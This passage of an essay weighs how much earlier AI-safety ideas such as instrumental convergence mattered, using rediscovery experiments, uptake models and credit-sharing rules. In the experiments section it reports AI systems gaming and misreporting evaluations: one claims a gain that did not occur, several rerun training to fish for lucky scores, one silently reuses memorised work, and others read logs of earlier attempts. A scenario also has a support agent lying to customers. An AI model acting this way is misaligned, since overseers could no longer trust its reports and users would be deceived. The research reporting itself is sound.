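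One way to correct for selection bias is to choose the sample before looking for the idea. For example, an analyst could read every story about computers in one year's science fiction magazines and count those in which a machine protects itself in order to achieve some other goal. Three such stories out of five would suggest that the idea was easy to find, while three out of 500 would suggest that it was hard to find. An analyst who had a list of only those three stories couldn't tell which was the case.

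The same timeline also leaves out repeats. When a commenter suggested *The Terminator* (1984), the reply was that it had introduced no important new ideas. That rule is sensible for a history of firsts, but measuring rediscovery requires a record of independent repeats.

Hindsight can also lead someone who knows the modern idea to find it in an old text that means something else. Muehlhauser writes that Good's 1970 essay describes a possible form of "pointless" optimization by a superintelligence. Good was imagining a complex society of machines that outlives humanity, and he called it pointless only because the machines might not be conscious. He even thought it would be better than many human societies, in which most people had been miserable. A reader today would instead think of a machine that fills the world with something worthless, such as paperclips, because its goal is wrong. Good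 anticipated later concerns about a future without consciousness, but in this passage he didn't anticipate the argument about machines with the wrong goals.

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) is a closer match for the idea Muehlhauser finds in it. Its machines, ordered "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", interfere in every part of human life and lobotomize people who resist. This is a clear instance of an instruction that goes wrong when a machine follows it too well. Muehlhauser also connects the story with the later claim that human values are too complex to capture in simple rules. One story about one rule doesn't establish that claim, so the story should count as an observed instance and not as the general claim.

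Hindsight also makes a discovery seem more inevitable than it was. The philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani warns in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* that people line up the coincidences behind a discovery and conclude that it must have been "in the air". A partial remedy is to take an old passage that seems to anticipate the idea and give it, without its modern label, to readers who don't know the idea. If they can't state the claim after reading the passage, the passage probably doesn't state it either. Reviews from the time can also show whether readers found the claim there.

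### Science divided by war and politics

When a war or a closed border separates two groups of scientists, each group has to work without the other's discoveries. Historians can then compare the work of whole communities instead of choosing famous cases.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the First World War and the subsequent boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies. To measure how far the two sides' research diverged, they compared each paper's title with the five most similar titles from its own country and the five most similar from the other side. Before 1914, the two sets were about equally similar to the paper's title. A gap opened during the war and stopped growing when journals began to circulate again, but it did not close completely.

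If each side had been about to make the other's discoveries anyway, losing contact should have done little harm. To test this, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. They found that the first group introduced fewer new scientific words, including words that later appeared in patents. Scientists who relied on the top 1% of research lost twice as much productivity as those who relied on the top 3%. The researchers also found that the interruption sharply reduced research that earned Nobel Prize nominations.

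The best foreign work was therefore hard to replace, at least for several years. This qualifies the finding that promising problems attract more rivals, because a problem can attract many people and still depend on a few results that nobody else is ready to produce. However, the cut-off scientists had also lost contact with foreign colleagues, so missing ideas may explain only part of the decline.

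The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Andrey Kolmogorov began producing important results on probability in the 1930s and built a school of mathematicians at Moscow State University over four decades. One of its members, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem in the 1950s and founded symplectic topology. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, quoted in New Things Under the Sun, write that American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than would be expected for the size of their community.

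Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet work became less productive after 1992, when many Soviet mathematicians emigrated. These Americans were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. Soviet mathematicians made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they had greatly increased the total.

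The unchanged total doesn't show that the Americans had been missing little, because the number of jobs and the space in journals may have kept it from rising even if the Soviet results were new to American readers. The contrast between fields is better evidence. Without a founder like Kolmogorov, a much larger community of capable mathematicians left some areas almost unexplored for decades.

This matters for AI safety because most people known to have stated the general claim about instrumental convergence belonged to one small circle. The estimated delay of 6 to 12 years assumes that Yudkowsky is missing but the Extropians list and the Singularity Institute still exist. Without the whole circle, the delay could have been much longer. The isolation studies suggest that outsiders might have been working on different questions rather than approaching the same idea more slowly. Someone who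 draws people to a neglected question may therefore be harder to replace than anyone who later answers it.

### Lost knowledge and ignored papers

Sometimes people lose an idea completely, and historians can see how long rediscovery took. In 1901, divers found the Antikythera mechanism in a shipwreck. Greek craftsmen built this geared bronze device about two thousand years ago to predict the positions of the Sun and Moon, and the next known device of similar complexity dates from more than a thousand years later.

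That gap may be misleading, since people melted down old bronze and could have destroyed other such devices. We also can't calculate an average delay before rediscovery from known cases of lost knowledge, because they leave out ideas that nobody ever recovered and may miss those rediscovered so quickly that historians never noticed the loss.

An idea can go unnoticed for centuries, even when the necessary knowledge is available, if people have no reason to look for it. In 1899 the mathematician Frank Morley found that if you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the dividing lines nearest each side meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Geometers had studied triangles for more than two thousand years without noticing this, as far as anyone knows. They may have avoided dividing angles into three because a ruler and compass can't do it for most angles.

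In the early 1900s, the French chemist Edouard Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that a film left by an evaporated chemical held the broken pieces together. Pievani recounts that he put this shatterproof glass in a cupboard and returned to it only when the growing car market created demand for it. Someone else would probably have developed a similar glass around then too. The same may be true of AI safety methods that become useful only once companies have powerful systems to sell.

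Bibliometricians, who study patterns of publication and citation, use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that readers ignore for decades and then start citing heavily. A well-known example is the 1935 paper in which Einstein and two colleagues questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete.

The years in which a paper is ignored are useful for estimating its idea's arrival rate, because few people have learned the idea from the paper. If others find the idea in that time, as Tennenholtz probably did with Howard's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can't have been very hard to find. Decades of neglect without rediscovery are evidence of a low arrival rate, though perhaps only because nobody cared about the problem.

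### Testing whether an AI system can find the idea

A newer approach is to give an AI system only the knowledge that came before an idea and see whether it finds the idea. Unlike history, this experiment can be repeated, but it is hard to ensure that the system's training data doesn't already contain the idea.

One solution is to test a model on work published after its training data ends. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported such an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for further training a language model, one that would beat a strong existing method. The comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing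 on AI chips and no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. The figure was 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar running times and counted only the part of the gain that fell within the task. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed that it had. Both systems had also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

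Sol's 15% is a share of the performance gain, not a 15% chance of rediscovering SDPO. Sol seems to have copied older methods, so it may not have come close to the new idea.

Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, it couldn't match the original result. Its difficulty was therefore partly in carrying out the idea, so its failure without the paper doesn't show that SDPO was hard to think of. Researchers could test replaceability better by asking the system only for a proposal and having experts judge whether it contains the essential idea.

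#### Models trained on old text

For older ideas, researchers need a model trained without any later text, because telling a modern model to imitate the period isn't enough. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) that modern models did not write convincingly as people from the past when prompted. They also tried a model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, which avoided later ideas but wrote less fluently and coherently.

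Much larger models of this kind appeared in 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether these models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Turing described in 1936. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

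Talkie is still far from doing so. Given some example Python programs, it could write a few correct new ones, but only single lines or small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction". Later knowledge can enter the training text through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books.

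Luo, Shinnick and colleagues measured this leakage in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained a model called TypewriterLM on text up to 1913 and asked it and several similar models about historical events. The table uses their looser standard, which accepts an answer that adds correct information even if it gets the year wrong.

| Model | Latest training text | Earlier events it knew | Later events it knew |
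|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

A model that knows little can appear free of leakage in the last column. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage, but it also knew almost nothing about earlier events. TypewriterLM had a lower leakage rate than Talkie, but its leakage was higher relative to what it knew about the past (about 3%, compared with 1.7%).

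Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, including its knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that started before 1913. The library catalogue dated every volume by the year its series began, so later volumes passed the filter. A low average leakage rate therefore doesn't prove that a particular idea is absent from the training text. Researchers also need to search the text for that idea, including paraphrases and earlier names.

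#### Making a model forget

A cheaper option is to train a modern model to stop recalling one idea, a technique called unlearning. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did this with 20 well-known algorithms and three fairly small models. They gave each model problems that required the missing algorithm. Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model.

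The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with the lowest difficulty ratings and none of the six with the highest. The one they missed among the 12 finds an item that makes up more than half of a list by going through the list once, storing only one candidate and a running count. No model found this method unaided, but with step-by-step hints, two models succeeded in at least 87% of attempts.

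Unlearning doesn't reliably remove knowledge. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), which proposed this kind of test for scientific results, notes that a little extra training or the right prompt can often bring back the supposedly forgotten material. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could reinvent.

The tasks also gave the model information that the original inventors didn't have. One prompt asked for a way to find the shortest routes through a network and specified how fast it had to be, which implied that a method that fast existed.

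#### What success and failure would show

If a model rediscovered an idea without leaked knowledge of it, that would show that someone with the earlier knowledge and the right question could have found the idea, but not how soon. Thousands of attempts by a model in one week have no obvious equivalent in years of human research.

A model's failure to rediscover an idea may reflect the model's limits instead of the idea's difficulty. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models lack a mechanism for producing new explanatory hypotheses, using general relativity as the example. Models have since solved major open problems in mathematics, so general claims about their limits are risky. But people had already stated those problems precisely, whereas part of Einstein's achievement was deciding what needed explaining.

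Researchers could calibrate the test on discoveries whose history they know. Suppose a model without leaked knowledge finds 60% of the ideas that several people found independently, but only 20% of the ideas that one person found decades before anyone else. A success on a new idea would then triple the odds that the idea was easy to find, and a failure would halve them.

Leakage weakens the evidence from success. Let $\ell$ be the chance that the model already knows the idea, and assume that it always succeeds if it does. Let $s$ and $r$ be its success rates without leakage on easy and hard ideas. A success then multiplies the odds that the idea was easy by

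$$\frac{\ell+(1-\ell)s}{\ell+(1-\ell)r}$$

With $s=0.6$, $r=0.2$ and a 30% chance of leakage, the ratio is $0.72/0.44$, or about 1.6, instead of 3. A failure still halves the odds, because on this assumption it rules out leakage.

Real models don't always fit that assumption. Models newer than those in Epoch's main experiment had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method on part of SDPO without saying so. Owen and Bye concluded that it had mostly relied on memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to use SDPO, but gave up after several poor results. Leaked knowledge can therefore help a model, but it doesn't guarantee success.

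Researchers can check whether a model has already seen the answer, but each check has gaps. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten recent papers and found that none could describe the papers, but it acknowledges that a model might still know a paper's method in other words. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, compared tasks of similar difficulty from before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs. It found no strong sign of leakage, but had few tasks in each group. Invented worlds with hidden rules avoid the problem of published answers, but ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, found that agents sometimes read the logs of earlier attempts instead of working out the rules.

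Testing whether a model could rediscover instrumental convergence would require one trained only on text from before Yudkowsky's 2001 paper. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built by other researchers mainly for finance, that have a separate training cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. The largest has only 4 billion parameters, so its failure to rediscover the idea would be weak evidence that the idea was hard to discover.

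The wording of the question would matter even more. If researchers asked why a theorem-proving machine might resist being switched off, they would supply most of the idea themselves. It would be fairer to ask what could go wrong with very capable machines and check whether the model's answer includes the idea that different goals lead to the same behaviour. Even then, the training text would have to exclude mailing-list posts from the late 1990s that already contained the argument.

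## What an earlier arrival was worth

Without Yudkowsky, the general claim of instrumental convergence would probably have appeared 6 to 12 years later, but the length of the delay doesn't measure how much the world would have lost. By Bostrom's principle, a discovery is worth what people gain from having the information sooner, and they gain nothing from a safety idea until they act on it. They may also have to act by a certain date, because a warning about dangerous systems is of little use once companies have deployed them.

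### A model with a deadline

Suppose that an idea arrives in year $A$, and that people take $U$ years to learn it, believe it and start acting on it. Suppose also that they have nothing to apply it to before year $R$, perhaps because nobody has built the kind of system it concerns. They start using the idea in year

$$S=\max(R,\,A+U)$$

which is the later of the two dates. The deadline $D$ is the year in which companies deploy dangerous systems. If every year of use before the deadline brings the same benefit $b$, the total benefit is

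$$b\cdot\max(0,\,D-S)$$

An earlier arrival is worth this total for the actual date minus the total for the date the idea would otherwise have arrived.

Suppose an idea arrived in 2001 and would otherwise have arrived in 2007, and suppose, purely for illustration, that the deadline is 2030. If uptake takes five years but engineers have no systems to use the idea on until 2017, they start in 2017 either way, so the six-year difference gives them no extra time to use it before the deadline.

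Now suppose that engineers could use the idea at any time, but they always take it up ten years after it arrives, because persuading sceptics and training new researchers takes that long. They start in 2011 if the idea arrives in 2001, and in 2017 if it arrives in 2007. The six-year delay in arrival delays use by six years too, so the world gets 13 years of use before the 2030 deadline instead of 19. With a deadline of 2014, it would get none instead of three. With a deadline of 2010, the idea would come too late either way.

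If someone publishes an idea in 2001 and nobody acts on it for a decade, the value of publishing early depends on what ended the neglect. Early publication helped if the idea had been slowly winning people over, but made no difference if everyone ignored it until the technology changed. These two histories would look the same from outside for years, so a decade of neglect doesn't show that early publication was pointless.

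Some ideas, such as a test that a company runs once before it releases a system, only need to be in use when the deadline comes. For these ideas, six extra years of use matter only if the deadline falls within them. If the deadline is equally likely to be any year from 2011 to 2050, and uptake takes ten years, there is a 15% chance that it falls between 2011 and 2016, so the earlier arrival is worth 15% as much as the idea itself.

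Assuming a fixed ten years for uptake may overstate the effect of a late arrival, because an idea that arrives later can spread faster when more people are already interested. If uptake took ten years from 2001 but only six from 2007, engineers would start using the idea in 2013 instead of 2011, so a six-year delay in arrival would delay its use by only two years.

### Good's hope for 1980

I. J. Good's 1970 essay shows how long people can take to adopt an idea. Good explained why people couldn't simply cut the power to a dangerous machine, and he hoped that by 1980 "the implications and the safeguards will have been thoroughly discussed". He gave this as his main reason for raising the subject and called for an association to consider it.

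*AI Risk & Opportunity* lists only two further contributions from the 1970s. One is a 1974 paper by Julius Lukasiewicz, who thought people could hardly hope to predict the effects of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. The other is Ryan's novel about the program P-1. The next entry, from 1982, is by Good himself. The timeline leaves out discussions that added nothing new, so people may have talked about the subject more than it suggests. But a thorough discussion of safeguards would surely have produced some new ideas.

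The association took longer still. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) dates the Singularity Institute to 2000. The institute initially aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to humanity's survival, followed in 2005.

If Good had written his essay in 1976, it is hard to see what would have been different by 1980 or even 1990. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did draw heavily on Good's better-known idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, for an influential essay in 1993. But Good had set out that idea by 1965, so a six-year delay would still have left Vinge more than twenty years to come across it.

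### What *Superintelligence* changed

Many of the arguments in Bostrom's 2014 book were already years old, and Burden describes it as bringing existing ideas together, so its effect on people who already knew those ideas is good evidence about uptake. The most detailed account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

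Karnofsky first heard Yudkowsky's arguments in 2007. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalls finding them fascinating and accepting that a powerful AI would not necessarily share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky took this to mean that experts knew of strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them. In 2012 he published a long critique arguing, among other things, that future AI might work as a tool that answers questions rather than an agent that pursues goals.

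Karnofsky began to doubt this explanation in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons to dismiss them. Then *Superintelligence* came out. He had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, more clearly and carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher make his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist. Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the area later that year.

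Karnofsky, then, took up the arguments eight years after he first heard them, and the book mainly helped by showing him how experts would react to them. Someone else could have supplied the arguments, since MIRI already had. It is less clear who else could have got prominent people to respond to them in public. Friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so the book may have supplied those researchers with the arguments as well.

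He might have changed his mind without the book, though perhaps later. In June 2014, the month before its publication, he wrote that the lack of work on AI risk was probably unjustified and that he hoped to make it a priority. He also names other causes, including the success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), which made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. For the wider field, Burden suggests only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed. Deep learning took off in 2012 and the book appeared in 2014, so we can't separate their effects by the timing of that growth.

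In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Sam Altman called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also gave a version of instrumental convergence, though he doesn't say whether he got it from Bostrom. He says he learned about specification gaming as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he found that programs often achieve their objective in unpredicted ways. He didn't need the book to learn this, though it may have helped persuade him that AI was dangerous.

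Even a bestseller reached only part of its potential audience. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained that many senior intellectuals were still unaware of recent thinking about superintelligence, and that people tended to reduce any complex new idea to a familiar cliché.

### Ten hours on a list

Someone can also speed up uptake without having a new idea. Victoria Krakovna later estimated that she had spent about ten hours creating and maintaining her list of specification gaming examples. The list had 30 examples when she announced it in April 2018, and readers had since contributed 20 more. She thought it had been surprisingly influential for so little work, and gave most of the credit to the people who had found and summarized the examples.

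Krakovna judged this mainly by how often she saw people use and refer to the list, including many who posted their favourite examples on Twitter. According to a comment under the list's announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a burst of attention had also brought in new submissions. Krakovna also drew on her own experience of explaining the problem. People who heard one example tended to reply that the designer could just close the loophole, but this reply was much less convincing after 50 examples. One reader said they had to invent examples in conversation before the list existed, and couldn't claim any of them had really happened.

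She also found the list useful in research, because it helped her distinguish reward tampering from the gaming of a badly designed reward. Two years after the list came out, Krakovna and colleagues published a DeepMind article on specification gaming. Its nine authors included Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. The article shows that a leading AI company took the subject seriously, but since Krakovna worked there and was the first author, it isn't independent evidence that the list persuaded anyone.

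None of this evidence is about decisions. Krakovna didn't count the projects people started or the systems they changed because of the list, and another reader enjoyed the examples but found the point so obvious that they struggled to see why anyone needed convincing. Someone else might also have made a similar list soon, since several people were collecting examples in early 2018. But the list took only ten hours, so it was worth making if it brought forward even a few researchers' work on the problem by a month.

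### When an earlier idea does harm

The deadline in the model has so far been fixed. But a warning that AI could become extremely powerful also gives ambitious people a reason to build it. If an idea's earlier arrival brings the deadline forward by $h$ years, the world loses $h$ years in which to use the idea. With the same dates as before and $h=2$, the deadline moves from 2030 to 2028.

| What delays use of the idea | Start of use if it arrives in 2001 | Start of use if it arrives in 2007 | Years of use gained by earlier arrival, fixed deadline | Years gained if the deadline moves to 2028 |
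|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to use it on until 2017 | 2017 | 2017 | 0 | −2 |
| Uptake always takes ten years | 2011 | 2017 | 6 | 4 |

An early warning is most likely to do harm when nobody can use it yet, because it can still attract people who want to build the technology.

OpenAI's history suggests that this happens, because Altman's belief that AI was dangerous gave him a reason to start another company to build it. In May 2015, the same year as his post on machine intelligence, he told the entrepreneur Elon Musk in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men helped to found OpenAI that December.

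In a February 2023 tweet that Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman had a motive to exaggerate, since Yudkowsky was a prominent critic of his company, and the email doesn't mention Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky agrees that OpenAI's launch had enormous consequences, and has written that it badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

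How far all this moved the deadline is very uncertain. Commenters on LessWrong have guessed that Yudkowsky and the people around him brought it forward by anything from six months to about five years. If uptake always takes ten years, an idea that arrives six years early still gains at least a year of use. If nobody can use the idea until 2017, the same acceleration removes up to five years of use. These guesses cover a whole community's influence, so they overstate any single idea's effect.

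One commenter gave a good reason to prefer the lower figures. Demand from video games and other industries would have kept making chips cheaper, so a world that started serious work on AI ten years later would have had much better hardware and might have narrowed the gap to four years. The commenter also thought it could be worth giving up a few years to have leading companies that at least profess to care about safety. In the model, such companies would raise $b$, the benefit of each year of use, because they would do more with the idea.

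### Whether an early statement shapes a field

People who think these ideas were inevitable believe their originators could have changed little. By the 1990s, intelligent machines were a standard topic in philosophy courses, robot takeovers were common in fiction, and futurists were predicting when computers would overtake people. One commenter who stressed this background guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them, the world in 2025 would look much the same, except that AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind and there would be less work on making it safe. So even this sceptic thought the originators had increased the amount of safety work, as they had hoped to do.

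The opposing argument is that an early statement recruits people, who then recruit others. If a field grows by 20% a year through its own recruiting, starting six years earlier makes it about three times as large at any later date. But if its growth depends on how impressive AI has become, the head start soon disappears, because most people join when the technology starts to worry them.

A 2020 survey gives some support to the argument about recruiting. Open Philanthropy asked 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work on humanity's long-term future, what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the most important influences by several measures. Each seemed to have mattered more than some entire organizations. Books, blogs and other written works received 20–30% of the credit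 given to the 34 influences the survey listed.

The survey can't show how many of these people would have joined anyway. Open Philanthropy invited people it thought promising, so it heard little from anyone who had read the same books and lost interest. Respondents also knew that a major funder would see their names. Their answers also depended on the wording. Open Philanthropy asked what had helped them most out of everything in their lives, and later which of 34 listed influences had helped most, and about a fifth of a sample of 50 people gave inconsistent answers. The published scores also don't subtract the influence that another book might have had if Bostrom's had not existed.

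Karnofsky's search for experts is better evidence that the originators had few substitutes. He had assumed that such an important subject must already have a community of specialists, and spent years expecting to find one. By 2016 he had concluded that no established field covered it, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. If another group had been about to take up these ideas, a funder looking for such a group would probably have noticed. This suggests that without the originators, much less work would have been done on AI safety before 2015, though interest could still have surged a few years later, when AI became more capable.

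### A history without the safety community

In a counterfactual scenario posted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky never speaks to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist, and nobody takes human-level AI seriously outside science fiction. Cloud companies sell language models as dull business software, and the models reach the scale of GPT-3.5 only in 2025, about three years later than in reality.

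Specification gaming still occurs. A telephone company scores an automated agent on how many complaints it closes per minute, and the agent learns to close them by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. An equivalent of Krakovna's list appears in 2026, eight years late, but engineers treat it as a set of faults to fix rather than a warning about more capable systems. Companies then discover how much they can gain by training larger models, and progress speeds up. By 2028 AI has nearly reached the level given in a fast forecast for the real world, and people start to worry about safety only after they have handed much of their infrastructure over to AI systems.

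The author admits that none of this is evidence, but still concludes that a later start would by default mean faster progress and much less attention to safety. The scenario shows that this outcome is coherent, and it makes the reasoning specific enough to check. Anyone who assumes that a world without Yudkowsky would have had slower AI and more time to prepare has to explain why companies wouldn't have caught up as they do in the scenario.

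To catch up so quickly, the companies in the scenario need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and in reality a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. The scenario assumes that European regulators push ASML into licensing its technology to several other firms during the pandemic. This licensing has no obvious connection with whether Yudkowsky ever spoke to Altman. Without it, AI might have stayed years behind, and the safety community's absence would look less harmful.

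The scenario also changes too much at once to measure any one person's influence. It removes Yudkowsky's conversations and assumes that Russell and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton never worry about AI, although either might have worried about it without Yudkowsky. A commenter in another discussion listed Hassabis among the people who would have worked on AI anyway. A better exercise would be to remove one person or one book and have several people with different views work out the consequences separately. They could then look for evidence about the steps on which they disagreed.

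In reply to the commenter who expected a similar world by 2025, the author pointed to the large differences between AI companies that began with a concern for safety and those that didn't. This comparison is more useful than the story, but it is also limited, because even the companies that care least about safety hire from the same pool of researchers and have read the same warnings. None of them shows what a company would do if nobody had ever raised the subject.

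## How to credit originators when others arrived too

People give credit for several purposes, and a rule that serves one may serve another badly. The priority rule credits whoever published first, which encourages people to disclose what they find. A funder deciding where to direct effort next needs to know a person's marginal contribution, which is what the world would have lost without them. A sharing rule divides credit for a joint result among everyone who contributed. Praise for skill depends on how well someone worked, regardless of who else succeeded.

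### Priority and Stigler's law

In a 1957 lecture, Merton argued that scientists are rewarded for their work with recognition for being first. Once they publish a finding, anyone may use it, and they keep only that recognition. They can't get the recognition without publishing, so rewarding priority encourages prompt disclosure. Merton thought this also explained why colleagues with nothing to gain join priority disputes, since they see withheld credit as a breach of the rules.

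Scientists who lose a race to a discovery still get some of the credit. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists who lost a race usually still published, and that their papers received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners'. Fame also distorts how credit is divided. Merton later described a "Matthew effect", in which a famous scientist tends to get most of the credit when an unknown one independently makes the same discovery.

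In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed a law that scientists never name a discovery after the person who made it first. He attributed the law to Merton so that it would apply to itself. "Never" is an exaggeration, but Ohm's law fits, since Cavendish had found it decades earlier. People usually name an idea once it has become useful, and by then they know it through whoever made it useful, so the name is better evidence of who got the idea adopted than of who had it first.

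### One discovery under three rules

Suppose A finds an idea in year 0 and B finds it independently in year 4. If neither had existed, the world would have had it in year 14. Each year of having the idea is worth 1, so A and B together are responsible for a benefit of 14.

| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Marginal difference | 4 | 0 | 4 |
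| Shapley value | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Removing A alone delays the idea by four years, because B then supplies it. Removing B alone causes no delay, but removing both delays the idea by 14 years. The two individual delays add up to four years, which leaves 10 of the 14 years credited to neither A nor B.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way to share out the whole benefit. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time and averages what each person adds over every possible order. If A joins first, A adds 14 and B then adds nothing. If B joins first, B adds 10 and A then adds 4. The averages are

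$$A=\frac{14+4}{2}=9,\qquad B=\frac{10+0}{2}=5$$

Looking at the years separately gives the same numbers. Only A could have supplied the first four years, so A gets credit for all of them. Either could have supplied the other ten, so each gets credit for five.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers dividing credit by Shapley value to using marginal differences because the shares always add up to the total and equal contributors get equal shares. Newton and Leibniz would each get half the credit for calculus instead of none. The two teams that proved Parisi's conjecture on the same day would get credit for five years each, which resolves the puzzle Häggström raised about them.

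### When each rule misleads

Priority gives A the full 14 whether B arrives four years later or the next morning. It can't tell anyone how replaceable A was.

Someone choosing what to work on should go by the marginal difference, provided they know what others will do. If B had known that A had already succeeded, B should have worked on something else. But if A had a 30% chance of failing when B began, B's project had an expected value of 3 at that point, even though it turned out to add nothing. A funder who looked only at results would wrongly conclude that backing B had been a mistake.

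Marginal differences can also add up to more than the total effect. In one of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator that recommends it, a philosopher who popularizes it and a donor. If all four are essential, each can claim to have saved a whole life, because the life would have been lost if any one of them had been missing. The Shapley value gives each a quarter of the credit.

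The marginal rule also excuses people who do harm together. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage. None of them made a difference, since the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame. A commenter on *Leading the Parade*, a LessWrong post about credit, wanted to hold AI companies responsible for risky work even if a rival would have done it.

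Sempere goes further and recommends that people choose projects by their Shapley value. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each considers only their marginal impact, they may both stay with the joint project, because leaving it would lose 15 and gain only 10. The Shapley value credits each of them with only 7.5 for the joint project, so both prefer the separate projects, which are worth 20 in total. This is good advice while both are still deciding. But if Bob has irrevocably paid for the joint project, Alice adds 15 by completing it and only 10 by going elsewhere, so she should treat his payment as fixed.

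The shares also depend on when the world would have had the idea without A or B, which nobody observes. If that date were year 24 instead of year 14, A's share would rise from 9 to 14 and B's from 5 to 10, but their marginal differences would still be 4 and 0. An analyst who knows only when A and B arrived can therefore calculate how much benefit would have been lost without A, but not how to divide the whole benefit.

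Shares of credit also depend on who counts as one contributor. If B is a team of two people and neither could have succeeded alone, counting them separately raises A's share to about 10.7 and leaves the team with 3.3, even though the discovery is the same. Sempere found the same problem in a hypothetical vaccination campaign, where a charity's cost per credited vaccination rose from $0.40 to $2.20 when he counted the government as ten organizations instead of one.

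### The argument over "Leading the Parade"

Wentworth defended the marginal view in *Leading the Parade*. The person in front of a marching band appears to lead it, but Wentworth claimed that if this person turned down a side street, the band would soon continue on its route. Newton and Leibniz were leading a parade in this sense, because each would have invented calculus without the other. Wentworth thought a third person would probably have invented it soon afterwards if both had been missing.

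On this view, fame is a very poor guide to who made a difference. Wentworth wanted someone to take a long list of discoveries, estimate how many years later each would otherwise have been made, and sort them by that delay. Bringing a discovery forward by just ten years could be close to the most that anyone has achieved. Wentworth asked GPT-4 for estimates and got nearly the same generic argument against almost every discoverer.

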